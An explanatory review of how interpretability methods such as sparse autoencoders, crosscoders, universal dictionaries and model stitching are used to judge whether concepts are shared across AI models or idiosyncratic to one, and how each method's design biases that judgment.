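# Telling shared from idiosyncratic concepts when one interpretation method is applied to many models

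## What does it mean for two models to share a concept?

Interpretability research studies which properties of the input a trained AI model tracks internally and how it uses them to produce an output. Much of this work examines one model at a time, but researchers increasingly apply a single method to several models and report which concepts the models share. A concept here is something a model represents internally, such as the fact that a passage is in French. If models share concepts, an analysis or safety tool built for one model has some chance of working on another. A concept found in only one model may be a reason to examine that model more closely.

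### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point, or vector, in a space with one dimension per number. This space has 512 dimensions in the small research model Pythia-70M and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

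Most methods assume that a concept is a direction in this space. On that view an activation x is a weighted sum,

x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each w is the direction of one concept and each a is the strength with which that concept is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave this picture its standard form, and were careful to call it a non-trivial claim about networks. Part of their support for it was an old result on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

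A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a model plausibly needs many more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 90% of inputs, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

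Superposition causes interference, meaning that reading one concept also picks up a little of its neighbours. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two concepts share a single number. One concept pushes the number up by 1 and the other pushes it down by 1. A rule that reads positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second goes wrong only when both are present. If each concept occurs independently in 1% of inputs, this rule recovers about 99% of the variation in each. The best linear readout never recovers more than half, however rare the concepts are. So a simple linear test can do badly on a concept that is present, and a study that relies on one may wrongly report that a model lacks the concept.

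### The sparse autoencoder

Under superposition the individual numbers in an activation do not line up with individual concepts, and nobody knows the directions in advance. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to find them. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied to Pythia models, an encoder first turns the activation x into a longer list of strengths c, the sparse code:

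c = ReLU(Mx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrix M and the vector b. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

x̂ = Mᵀc = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + c₃f₃ + …

Each entry of c belongs to one latent, a unit of the learned dictionary. The vector f that goes with it is its decoder vector, the direction in activation space for which the latent stands. Training minimises

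‖x − x̂‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + |c₃| + …)

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the right-hand term penalises using many latents at once, and the constant α sets the balance between them. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed every decoder vector at length one, because the network could otherwise reduce the right-hand term by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller. Many later SAEs use a separate matrix for the decoder and replace the right-hand term with TopK, which keeps the k strongest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

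The latents can be easy to interpret. One in Pythia was active almost only on apostrophes, and subtracting it from the activation mainly lowered the model's predicted probability that an "s" would come next.

A latent is only a candidate for a concept. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random initial weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across runs. The model was the same in every run, so its concepts were too. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, qualify this somewhat. They find that the latents that recur carry most of the useful signal, and that the unstable ones reflect small regions of activation space that each run divides differently.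 Much of the literature calls both concepts and latents "features", which makes the difference easy to miss.

### Three claims in one sentence

"Models A and B share the concept of a tide" can mean any of the following:

- the method reports similar latents for A and B;
- A and B both represent tides;
- A and B came to represent tides in the same way.

A study directly observes only whether latents are similar. A common procedure is to run the same text through both models and pair each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activation correlates most strongly with its own. But highly correlated latents can represent different concepts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the inner workings of image-recognition networks, gives the example of a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector, which would respond together nearly all the time on ordinary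 photographs.

The claim that both models represent tides can be stronger or weaker. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a concept. The weakest is that something about the concept can be decoded from the activations, a stronger one is that its actual direction has been recovered, and the strongest is that an account of it correctly predicts what the network will do in new conditions. Two models may match at one level and differ at another. For example, a concept could be decodable from both models but affect the behavior of only one. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) also treats the geometric form of a representation, its presence across models and its intelligibility to humans as separate matters, so two models could share a concept that no human description captures.

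Activations alone seldom show how models came to share a concept. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, used one procedure to extract directions for 21 emotions from twelve small models, then compared how the emotions were arranged relative to one another in each model. The arrangement was largely the same in five of the six model families, with rank correlations between families of 0.74 to 0.92. Jeong lists three explanations that the data could not distinguish: training to predict text may lead to this arrangement whatever the architecture, the training corpora may overlap, or the arrangement may be a property of human language itself.

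### Four causes of a match

Suppose a company trains model A, and a second team makes model B by fine-tuning A, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised set of texts. A rival company trains model C from a new random start, on web text that partly overlaps with A's. A researcher applies one method to all three models and finds a single latent that is active in each of them on passages about tides.

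| Cause | What happened | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Common descent | B kept a concept that A already had. | The latent is present in A before the fine-tuning, B's decoder vector points almost the same way, and models outside the family lack the latent even after reading similar text. |
| Independent learning | A and C each arrived at the concept because coastal text is hard to predict without it. | The latent appears again in models that start from fresh random weights and read no documents in common. |
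| Common data | A and C read the same much-copied tide almanac. | The latent fails to form in a model trained without the almanac, or it reflects the almanac's accidents, such as its misprints. |
| Method artefact | The method tied together latents that have nothing to do with one another. | The match survives when the researcher swaps in an untrained model, or disappears when the researcher analyses each model alone. |

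Biologists call the first of these homology and the second convergence. Several causes are probably at work here, because descent links A to B, but the match between A and C needs another explanation.

Jeong found that a base model and its fine-tuned version correlate at 0.92 or more in those five families, and that the closest match between separate models was between two generations of Llama. Both findings are consistent with models sharing concepts through descent. But related models usually share training data and design as well as ancestry, so a high score within a family does not isolate the effect of descent.

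Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of common training data than shared successes, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that language models from four families misjudge the same properties of the world's writing systems in the same direction, and attributes this to the web text they all draw on. The study's evidence comes from the models' written output rather than their activations, but the same reasoning would apply to latents.

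The method artefact is easiest to see where one dictionary serves several models at once, as in a crosscoder. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained such a dictionary on four language models and compared it with an earlier design, SPARC. SPARC showed the higher correlation between models when the active latents were selected jointly for all the models, but the lower correlation when they were selected separately for each model. Joint selection, they write, makes latents active together "by construction", so part of SPARC's agreement came from the selection rule.

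Independent learning and learning from common data differ in degree, because the training data of any two models trained on human writing has something in common, even if no document appears in both datasets.

### From convergent learning to the Platonic hypothesis

This question predates current language models. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched their units by correlation. Some units in one network had near-perfect counterparts in another, with correlations close to 1. For others, the best match had a correlation of only about 0.3. Groups of units matched better than single units. For example, one network might use six units to cover the variation in human faces where another used five, leaving one unit without a partner even though both networks covered the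 same variation. None of the networks descended from another, so descent can't explain the matches, but shared training data could, since all four saw the same images.

Olah and colleagues turned the observation into a general conjecture, the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.) They had found curve detectors in four image networks, and had also found some low-level detectors in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. They wrote that researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features if the strongest form of the hypothesis held, but would have to study a handful of important models one by one if it mostly failed. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language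 Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) proposed a weaker version for SAEs, in which the latents may differ between models while the geometric relations among them stay similar.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, go much further, arguing that networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They propose three pressures towards convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks are biased towards simple solutions. To compare two models, they find each item's nearest neighbours within a collection according to each model and count the overlap. Among 78 image models, the more capable ones agreed more with one another. Agreement between language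 and image models also rose with capability, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong. They also concede that AI researchers may be producing some of the convergence by favouring systems that resemble human thinking.

Later work has challenged the Platonic hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that most of the large-scale agreement disappeared after they corrected for chance, while agreement about close neighbours remained. The philosophical objections concern what representations are supposed to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but denies that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues describe it, is the kind of thing they could converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML*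 (2026) asks what determines a representation's content, and warns that without an answer, a spurious correlation can be mistaken for a shared view of the world. Evidence for the hypothesis also doesn't show that two models share a particular concept, because the hypothesis compares whole spaces, and two spaces can be broadly alike even if one lacks that concept.

### The same, up to what?

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that nobody can assess the truth of the Platonic hypothesis until its proponents specify two things: the object under comparison, and the transformations that leave it "the same". The coordinates of an activation space are partly arbitrary, so some changes to them ought not to count as differences. A group, in the mathematical sense, is a collection of such changes, any of which can be undone or combined with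 another. Three matter here:

- Affine transformations replace x by Ax + t, where A is any invertible matrix and t any shift. They preserve straight lines and the dimension of subspaces, but not angles or lengths.
- Similarities allow only rotation, reflection, shifting and uniform rescaling. They preserve angles as well, and so the cosine between two directions.
- Isometries rule out the rescaling too, and preserve distances.

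The choice of permissible maps can decide whether two models count as sharing a concept. Suppose a researcher compares two models, each with 4,096 numbers per activation, on 4,000 texts. If any invertible linear map is permissible, then except in degenerate cases some map will carry one set of activations exactly onto the other, and the models will appear to converge whatever they have learned. If only isometries are permissible, the models must agree on absolute distances, which models of different widths and designs generally cannot do. Existing tests fall near the middle option, mostly as a side effect of the similarity scores they use. SAEs add another choice because their reconstruction term measures ordinary distance. Stretching the activation space along one axis can therefore change which dictionary minimizes the training loss, even if the rest of the model compensates for the stretch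 and computes exactly what it did before.

A claim that two models share a concept also has to specify the texts used to compare them, because the models can agree on one body of text and differ on another. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise stresses that measured alignment depends on the comparison data as well as the models.

The tide latent shows what a complete claim would involve. B began as a copy of A, so it makes sense to measure the angle between their decoder vectors. If C's activations have a different number of dimensions, no such angle exists between A and C, and the researcher has to test whether the two latents' activations correlate over a stated collection of passages. Correlation ignores any shift or positive rescaling of a latent's strength, which is probably what the researcher wants. But A's latent might be active on the word "tide" wherever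 it occurs and C's only in passages about the sea, and a collection without advertisements for Tide laundry detergent might never reveal the difference.

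## How can one method describe several models at once?

A researcher can describe each model separately and then work out which latents correspond across models, or train a single system on all of the models together. Joint training fixes the correspondence in advance, but its objective affects how much the models appear to share.

### Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards

Lan and colleagues start with one SAE per model and pair each latent with the most strongly correlated latent in the other model's SAE. The two models need the same tokenizer because the correlation is computed over tokens.

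Every latent gets a partner this way, even if it has no real counterpart. Lan and colleagues therefore discard latents that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers. They keep a remaining pair only if its two latents share a word among the five tokens that activate each most strongly, and they drop cases in which several latents have the same partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remain.

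They then ask whether the surviving latents have the same geometric arrangement in both models, using two scores computed on the decoder vectors:

- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) discards the minor directions of variation in each set of vectors, finds the linear combinations of the rest that correlate best across the pairs, and averages those correlations.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every two latents within a model, then checks whether latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

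The SVCCA score between a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, and the RSA score was 0.195. Random pairings of the latents scored 0.009 and 0.0004, respectively. RSA is the stricter test because its score, unlike SVCCA's, changes when the space is stretched along some directions. Well-matched pairs of latents can still be arranged differently in each model. A set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

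These scores describe only the minority of latents that passed the filters. Removing the punctuation latents raised the scores significantly, which is reasonable if those pairs were bad matches. But requiring a common top word also guarantees that the remaining paired latents look alike, and it excludes latents that track the same concept through different words.

Training SAEs separately does not favour finding shared concepts. If anything, it makes two dictionaries look less alike than the models are, because each SAE depends on its random starting weights. The matching step makes the dictionaries look more alike, because it always picks the highest of thousands of correlations.

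### Comparative sharedness

Matching can also show which group of models a latent belongs to. *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025) compares 21 encoders, networks that turn an image or a text into activations. Multimodal models such as CLIP have one encoder for images and another for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar activations. Cornet and colleagues ran captioned photographs through all the encoders, which let them correlate an image latent with a text latent.

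For each latent i of a model M, ρᵢ(M→A) is its highest correlation with any latent of model A. The score from M to A is the average of these values, with more weight on latents that are more active overall. Among ten large encoders, the average score was 0.46 between image encoders, 0.37 between text encoders, and only about 0.2 between an image encoder and a text encoder. The score depends on direction because one model's dictionary can contain counterparts for most of another's latents as well as many other latents. It was 0.58 from the text encoder of SigLIP2 to the language model BERT, but 0.29 from BERT to SigLIP2.

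Comparative sharedness applies the same idea to a single latent. It is high if the latent has a good match in A and a poor one in B:

Δᵢ = Sᵢ × (ρᵢ(M→A)² − ρᵢ(M→B)²)

Here Sᵢ is the latent's total activation over the dataset. Squaring the correlations favours latents with at least one strong match. Before weighting, a latent with correlations of 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.55, while one with correlations of 0.5 and 0 scores only 0.25, although both pairs differ by 0.5. To compare two groups of models, Cornet and colleagues use the lowest correlation in the group that should share the latent and the highest in the group that should not.

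Cornet and colleagues used this to look for latents that CLIP's image encoder shares with other caption-trained models but not with three image models trained without captions. To screen out latents that a rerun would not reproduce, they also added a second SAE of CLIP, trained from a different random start, to the group that should share the latent. One high-scoring latent responded to elephants, zebras and giraffes, and another to horses, skis, bicycles and jet skis, all of which a person can ride. Latents for zebras alone did not score highly. Many of the high-scoring latents resembled ones that CLIP's image encoder shares with text encoders, so the researchers attribute them to training on text.

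The weight Sᵢ can make idiosyncratic concepts hard to find, because a rarely active latent gets a low score however exclusive it is.

### Universal sparse autoencoders

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) built the correspondence between models into the training. They used three image models: ViT, trained to classify images; SigLIP, trained on images with captions; and DinoV2, trained on images alone. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of 6,144 latents.

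At each training step, the procedure picks one model i at random and encodes its activation into a sparse code c. Every model's decoder then has to rebuild that model's own activation from this one code:

c = TopK(M⁽ⁱ⁾(x⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾))

x̂⁽ʲ⁾ = D⁽ʲ⁾c for every model j

The loss sums the reconstruction errors ‖x⁽ʲ⁾ − x̂⁽ʲ⁾‖ over all the models. If ViT supplies the code, the code must also predict SigLIP's and DinoV2's activations for the same image. A concept that all three models represent can reduce all three errors, while one that only ViT represents can reduce only ViT's. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that universal training "naturally selects for concepts that are well-represented across all models".

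They also checked how much of the universal dictionary an ordinary SAE would have found. They trained a separate SAE for each model and paired its decoder vectors one to one with those of the universal dictionary to maximize total cosine similarity. The two sets of vectors can be compared because they lie in the same activation space. Cosine similarity was above 0.5 for 38% of latents in ViT, 26% in DinoV2 and 23% in SigLIP. Random vectors with the same mean and variance produced no matches above that threshold.

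Between 62% and 77% of the universal latents had no close counterpart in the separately trained SAE. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that universal training finds concepts that separate training may miss. The joint objective may instead create latents that help predict one model from another but correspond to no single concept in either. Some of the gap may also be ordinary variation between training runs, which could be measured by making the same comparison between two separately trained SAEs of one model. The overlap was higher among the 1,000 latents most often active in all three models at once, so those latents are the least likely to be products of the joint training.

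Thasarathan and colleagues measure how evenly the models use a latent by computing the entropy of its activity across models, scaled so that 1 means all three use it equally and 0 means only one uses it. More than 1,000 latents scored at or near 1. A second cluster scored around 0.6, about what a latent would score if two models used it equally and the third never did. Very few latents scored below 0.2, as expected from an objective that favours sharing. Some latents were still exclusive to one model, including several that were active only for DinoV2 and tracked lines converging towards a vanishing point.

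Equal use of a latent is limited evidence of a shared concept, since two models can use it equally often on different images. The proportion of a latent's activity that coincided across all three models was 0.34 for SigLIP, 0.33 for ViT and 0.27 for DinoV2.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder reads all the models' activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design at Anthropic. One of its main uses is model diffing, the search for differences between two models, often a base model and its fine-tuned version. For models A and B, the encoder produces a single code

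c = ReLU(Mᴬxᴬ + Mᴮxᴮ + b)

and each model has its own decoder:

x̂ᴬ = c₁f₁ᴬ + c₂f₂ᴬ + …

x̂ᴮ = c₁f₁ᴮ + c₂f₂ᴮ + …

(each decoder also adds a constant vector, omitted here). Training minimises

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ cᵢ(‖fᵢᴬ‖ + ‖fᵢᴮ‖)

The last term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each latent's activation and the length of its decoder vectors.

Because the encoder reads both models, a latent's activity doesn't reveal which of them represents the concept. Researchers look at the decoders instead and compute the relative decoder norm:

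rᵢ = ‖fᵢᴮ‖ / (‖fᵢᴬ‖ + ‖fᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 0.5 means the latent contributes about equally to both reconstructions, so researchers call it shared. A value near 0 marks it as exclusive to A, and a value near 1 as exclusive to B. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, set the cut-offs at 0.05 and 0.95. They also measured the cosine between the two decoder vectors of each shared latent. Between a base model and its fine-tuned version, most of these cosines were close to 1, but some were negative. The researchers interpreted a low cosine as a sign that the two models use the same concept differently.

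The penalty sums the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors across models, so it does not favor merging two exclusive latents into a shared one. Suppose a concept needs a decoder vector of length 1 in each of two models. Per unit of activity, one shared latent has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, and two exclusive latents representing the same concept also have a total penalty of 2. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated, the shared latent's penalty would be only √2, or about 1.41. The concatenated version would also barely penalize keeping a little of a latent in the second model. Adding a vector of length 0.1 to a latent with a vector of length 1 in the first model would raise the penalty from 1 to 1.005, compared with 1.1 under the sum. Summing the lengths therefore drives small decoder vectors to zero, which is why exclusive latents appear at all.

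The limited size of the dictionary, by contrast, favors shared latents. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice, but it also reduces reconstruction error for both models. If the reduction outweighs the penalty, the latent's net benefit is about twice that of an exclusive one, though each takes up one place in the dictionary. When places are scarce, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe they are in practice, training prioritizes shared latents. The standard crosscoder can therefore err toward either shared or exclusive latents, and some later versions reserve part of the dictionary for each model.

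### Joint selection: SPARC and SharedSAE

A universal SAE encourages the models to use the same latents but doesn't force them to. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) adds a rule that does. Each model's encoder gives every latent a score. SPARC adds the scores across models, selects the k latents with the highest totals, and sets all others to zero in every model. Each model keeps its own strengths for the selected latents. The loss measures how well each model's code reconstructs both its own activation and those of the other models.

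To test the result, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues collected the 50 images that most activated each latent in each model and counted their human-assigned labels. They then measured the overlap between the label counts on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Selection of latents | Must models rebuild one another? | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | 0.80 |
| Joint | No | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 0.17 |
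| Universal SAE | Yes | 0.22 |

Joint selection alone produces most of the agreement, because every model's top 50 images come from the same pool. It also allows few differences between models. In the full version of SPARC, 84.4% of latents were active in all three of the encoders compared and 15.6% in none, so no latent was active in only some of them. This does not show that the encoders have no idiosyncratic concepts.

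SharedSAE, the four-model dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, keeps joint selection but rescales each model's scores before adding them, because activations in the four models differ in size by up to three orders of magnitude. Without rescaling, Gemma contributed 93% of the total, so its scores in effect determined which latents were selected for all four models. SharedSAE also selects latents using only one randomly chosen model's scores in half of the training steps. When 128 latents were later selected separately for each model on the same piece of text, 59 on average were common to all four.

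In one ablation, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement that models reconstruct one another's activations. Each model's reconstruction of its own activations fell only from 94.5% to 94.3% of what a dedicated SAE achieves, but the typical correlation of a latent across models fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the same models almost equally well and still give different impressions of how much those models share.

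The label "shared" is also more stable than the label "specific". Ognev and colleagues called a latent specific if only one model selected it on at least 0.1% of the text. Many apparent differences between models came from looking at too little text. When the sample was increased from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, 92% of the latents common to all four models kept that status, but only 22% of the specific latents did. Another 36% of the specific latents turned out to be shared, and the rest fell below the threshold in every model.

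Ognev and colleagues add a new model to a finished dictionary by freezing the list of latents and training only an encoder and decoder for that model. This saves work because the existing descriptions of latents carry over, but the dictionary cannot gain latents for the new model. Any concept idiosyncratic to that model must either be left in the reconstruction error or be represented by latents that mean something else.

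### A shared dictionary with private remainders

The gated bottleneck SAE, described in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026), represents both shared and model-specific concepts. Fixed random projections first give all the models' activations the same number of dimensions. A shared encoder then turns each model's projected activations into a sparse code. Each latent has a gate g between 0 and 1, which sends a fraction g of its strength to a shared dictionary and the rest to that model's private dictionary. The model's reconstruction is the sum of the two dictionaries' outputs.

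The loss has four terms:

- the error of the full reconstruction;
- the error of a reconstruction from the shared dictionary alone;
- a penalty when models use different shared latents, or different strengths, for the same input;
- the average of g(1 − g), which pushes each gate towards 0 or 1.

On ViT, SigLIP and DinoV2, the full reconstruction explained 60% of the variance, the shared dictionary alone 54%, and the private dictionaries alone 11%. These figures do not measure the proportions of shared and idiosyncratic concepts, because the loss rewards the shared dictionary for explaining as much as possible alone but has no matching term for the private ones. The reconstruction terms also do not require more than one model to use a given shared latent; only the alignment penalty encourages this. Zhu and Luo acknowledge that the split is also sensitive to the strength of the gate penalty,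 which they have no principled way to choose.

The comparison with earlier designs gives the shared dictionary an easier task. Its 54% was measured using the model's own activation, while the 41% for SPARC and 20% for a universal SAE were measured using one model's code to rebuild another model's activation.

### Maps between activation spaces

Model stitching compares whole activation spaces instead of individual latents. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fit two affine maps between a smaller and a larger language model:

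up(x) = Px + s

down(y) = Qy + t

Training brings up(x) close to the larger model's activation on the same token, and down(y) close to the smaller model's. It also penalises any failure to recover the original activation after applying up then down, or down then up.

Chen and colleagues test a map between two models by running the early layers of one, converting the activation, and passing the result through the later layers of the other. From GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, the prediction loss was 3.08, where lower is better. GPT-2 small alone scored 3.07 and GPT-2 medium 2.77, so the combination did about as well as the weaker model. From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, the loss was 3.28, clearly worse than either model alone.

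The maps can also transfer an SAE from the smaller model to the larger one. A decoder vector f in the smaller model becomes Pf in the larger one, and the new encoder first maps the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space. The transferred SAE works less well than one trained on the larger model, partly because it can only cover as many dimensions as the smaller model has. For a transfer from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, that is 512 of 768 dimensions. Using the transferred SAE as the starting point for further training still saved 30% to 50% of the computation needed to explain around 90% of the variance.

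A map can transfer some concepts better than others. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma 2 2B respond in a particular language and mapped them into the 9B model, where they worked well for some languages and poorly for others. Each pair of models also came from the same family and shared training data.

A separate map for every pair of models becomes impractical as the number of models grows. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connect each model to a common space through its own pair of linear adapters, so that a single SAE trained in that space can serve all of them. They train the adapters to translate activations accurately between models and to bring activations from the same text closer together. On held-out text of the same kind as the training data, an activation from one model could be matched to the corresponding activation from another more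 than 99% of the time.

But Kim and colleagues had screened the models first. They fitted a simple linear map from each candidate to Llama 3.2 3B and kept the candidate only if the map found the right text among 4,096 more than half the time. The models they kept scored at least 90%, and those they rejected scored 5% or less. The high agreement therefore holds for models that a linear map could already align, and is little evidence about models in general.

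### Borrowing another model's interpreter

With most of these methods, a person or another model must work out what a latent means. A natural-language autoencoder produces a description directly. One language model turns an activation into text, and a second is trained to rebuild the activation from that text. Each autoencoder normally works for only one layer of one model, and training a new one for every model would take a lot of compute.

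Kim and colleagues show how an interpreter built for one model can be used on another. They encode the second model's activation into the common space, decode it into the first model's space, and pass the result to the unchanged interpreter. They report that the interpreter remains usable for the other connected models.

The same route works in principle for a latent with decoder vector f. A researcher fits a linear map P between the two models' activations and gives the interpreter the mapped vector Pf. A small trial with latents from a Qwen model and an interpreter for a Gemma model suggests that the descriptions follow the original latents, although their meaning can drift. For example, the interpreter described a latent for preparing food as one for preparing mushrooms. An interpreter's style also makes all of its descriptions somewhat similar, so a fair test has to check that a description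 fits its own latent better than it fits the others.

Even an accurate description doesn't show that the second model has the concept, because the interpreter will describe any direction it receives, including one the second model never uses. The researcher would still need to check whether the second model's activations vary along Pf when the concept is present.

### Which way each design pushes

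| Design | What it optimises | Direction of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | Each model's own reconstruction, followed by a search for the best match | Towards difference in training, because runs vary; towards sharing in matching, because every latent gets its best partner |
| Comparative sharedness | The same, followed by a ranking of latents | Towards frequently active latents that separate two chosen groups |
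| Universal SAE | Reconstruction of every model from one model's code | Towards sharing |
| Standard crosscoder | Reconstruction of all models from a joint code, with a penalty on summed decoder lengths | Both ways: the penalty allows exclusive latents, but a small dictionary favours shared ones |
| SPARC | Reconstruction within and between models, with joint selection of latents | Strongly towards sharing |
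| SharedSAE | The same, with rescaled scores and one model selecting alone half the time | Towards sharing, but separate selection can reveal disagreement |
| Gated bottleneck SAE | Full reconstruction, shared-only reconstruction and alignment | Towards sharing, to a degree that depends on hand-set weights |
| Model stitching | Closeness of one model's mapped activations to the other's | Towards sharing; whatever the map cannot carry becomes error |
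| Common space with adapters | Translation between models and closeness of matching texts | Towards sharing, reinforced by the choice of models |
| Borrowed interpreter | Closeness of mapped activations; the interpreter stays fixed | Towards sharing, because any mapped direction gets a description |

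## How does the method decide which concepts can be found?

Crosscoders, universal SAEs and separately trained dictionaries link models in different ways, but they all turn activations into sparse codes. The rule that produces those codes limits which concepts each method can isolate.

### The encoder as a projection

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that an SAE's encoder works in two steps. It computes a score for every latent, v = Mx + b, and then projects v onto a set S of permitted codes, replacing v with the nearest point in S.

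A ReLU SAE allows any code without negative entries. A TopK SAE also allows at most k positive entries. For the scores (3, 1, −2), ReLU gives (3, 1, 0) and TopK with k = 1 gives (3, 0, 0).

Training an SAE is therefore a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another:

minimise Σ ‖x − Dc(x)‖² + λR(c(x))

where c(x) is the point π in S that minimises ‖Mx + b − π‖²

The columns of D are the decoder vectors, R is a sparsity penalty and λ is its weight. TopK needs no penalty because S already limits the number of active latents. The outer problem is much the same for every type of SAE, but the inner problem differs between types. If the encoder cannot produce a code, training cannot use that code, even if it would reconstruct the activation well.

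The set S also affects the shape of the region of activation space where a latent is active. A latent can represent a single concept only if that region fits the concept.

| Type | Permitted codes | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No negative entries | One side of a flat boundary | Those a flat boundary can separate from the rest |
| TopK | No negative entries, at most k above zero | A union of pyramid-shaped regions | Those that differ in angle and need similar numbers of latents |
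| SpaDE | No negative entries, all entries sum to 1 | Near a learned point | Those that lie far apart |

JumpReLU, a common variant that sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold, has the same limitation as ReLU.

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, which gives each latent a prototype, a point in activation space, and scores the latent by the squared distance between its prototype and the activation. If the squared distances for three latents are 0.2, 0.6 and 3, and the scaling constant is 1, the projection gives strengths of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The number of active latents can vary from one input to the next, whereas TopK always activates exactly k latents when at least k scores are positive.

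### What the different types miss

Hindupur and colleagues first tested the SAEs on clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. No straight line could separate the clusters near the origin from the others. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on every point in a cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but no more than 0.5 on one that a line could not. TopK did somewhat poorly on both, while SpaDE's best latents reached 1 on both.

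A second test used five clusters that occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other types could use more latents for the larger clusters.

The differences persisted in trained networks. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had latents that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In the image model DinoV2, SpaDE had the best-matching latents for all ten object classes tested. But these experiments used small dictionaries (200 latents for DinoV2) and concepts that never occur together, whereas a passage of text usually involves many concepts at once. The results are therefore better evidence that SAE types differ than that SpaDE is the best type. SpaDE can also split one concept into several overly specialised latents.

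*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when ReLU latents can separate a concept from everything else. It treats a concept as a set of activations with a convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the set. One latent can separate the concept only if its hull does not touch the hull of all other activations. Several latents can separate it together, with the concept counted as present only when all of them are active, as long as no other activations fall inside its hull. A cluster surrounded by other clusters therefore needs several latents. No number of latents combined this way can separate a ring-shaped concept that has another concept in the middle. Even when suitable latents exist, training may not find them.

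### Ten similar lists

These limits matter more when a researcher compares models. Suppose ten models share 60 concepts, all of which a flat boundary can separate. Each model also has 40 concepts of its own, and each of those forms a ring around some other concept. A ReLU SAE could return the same 60 clean latents for every model, even though any two models share only 60% of their concepts. Each model's other 40 concepts would end up in the reconstruction error or in latents that mix several concepts, where a researcher looking for matching latents would probably miss them.

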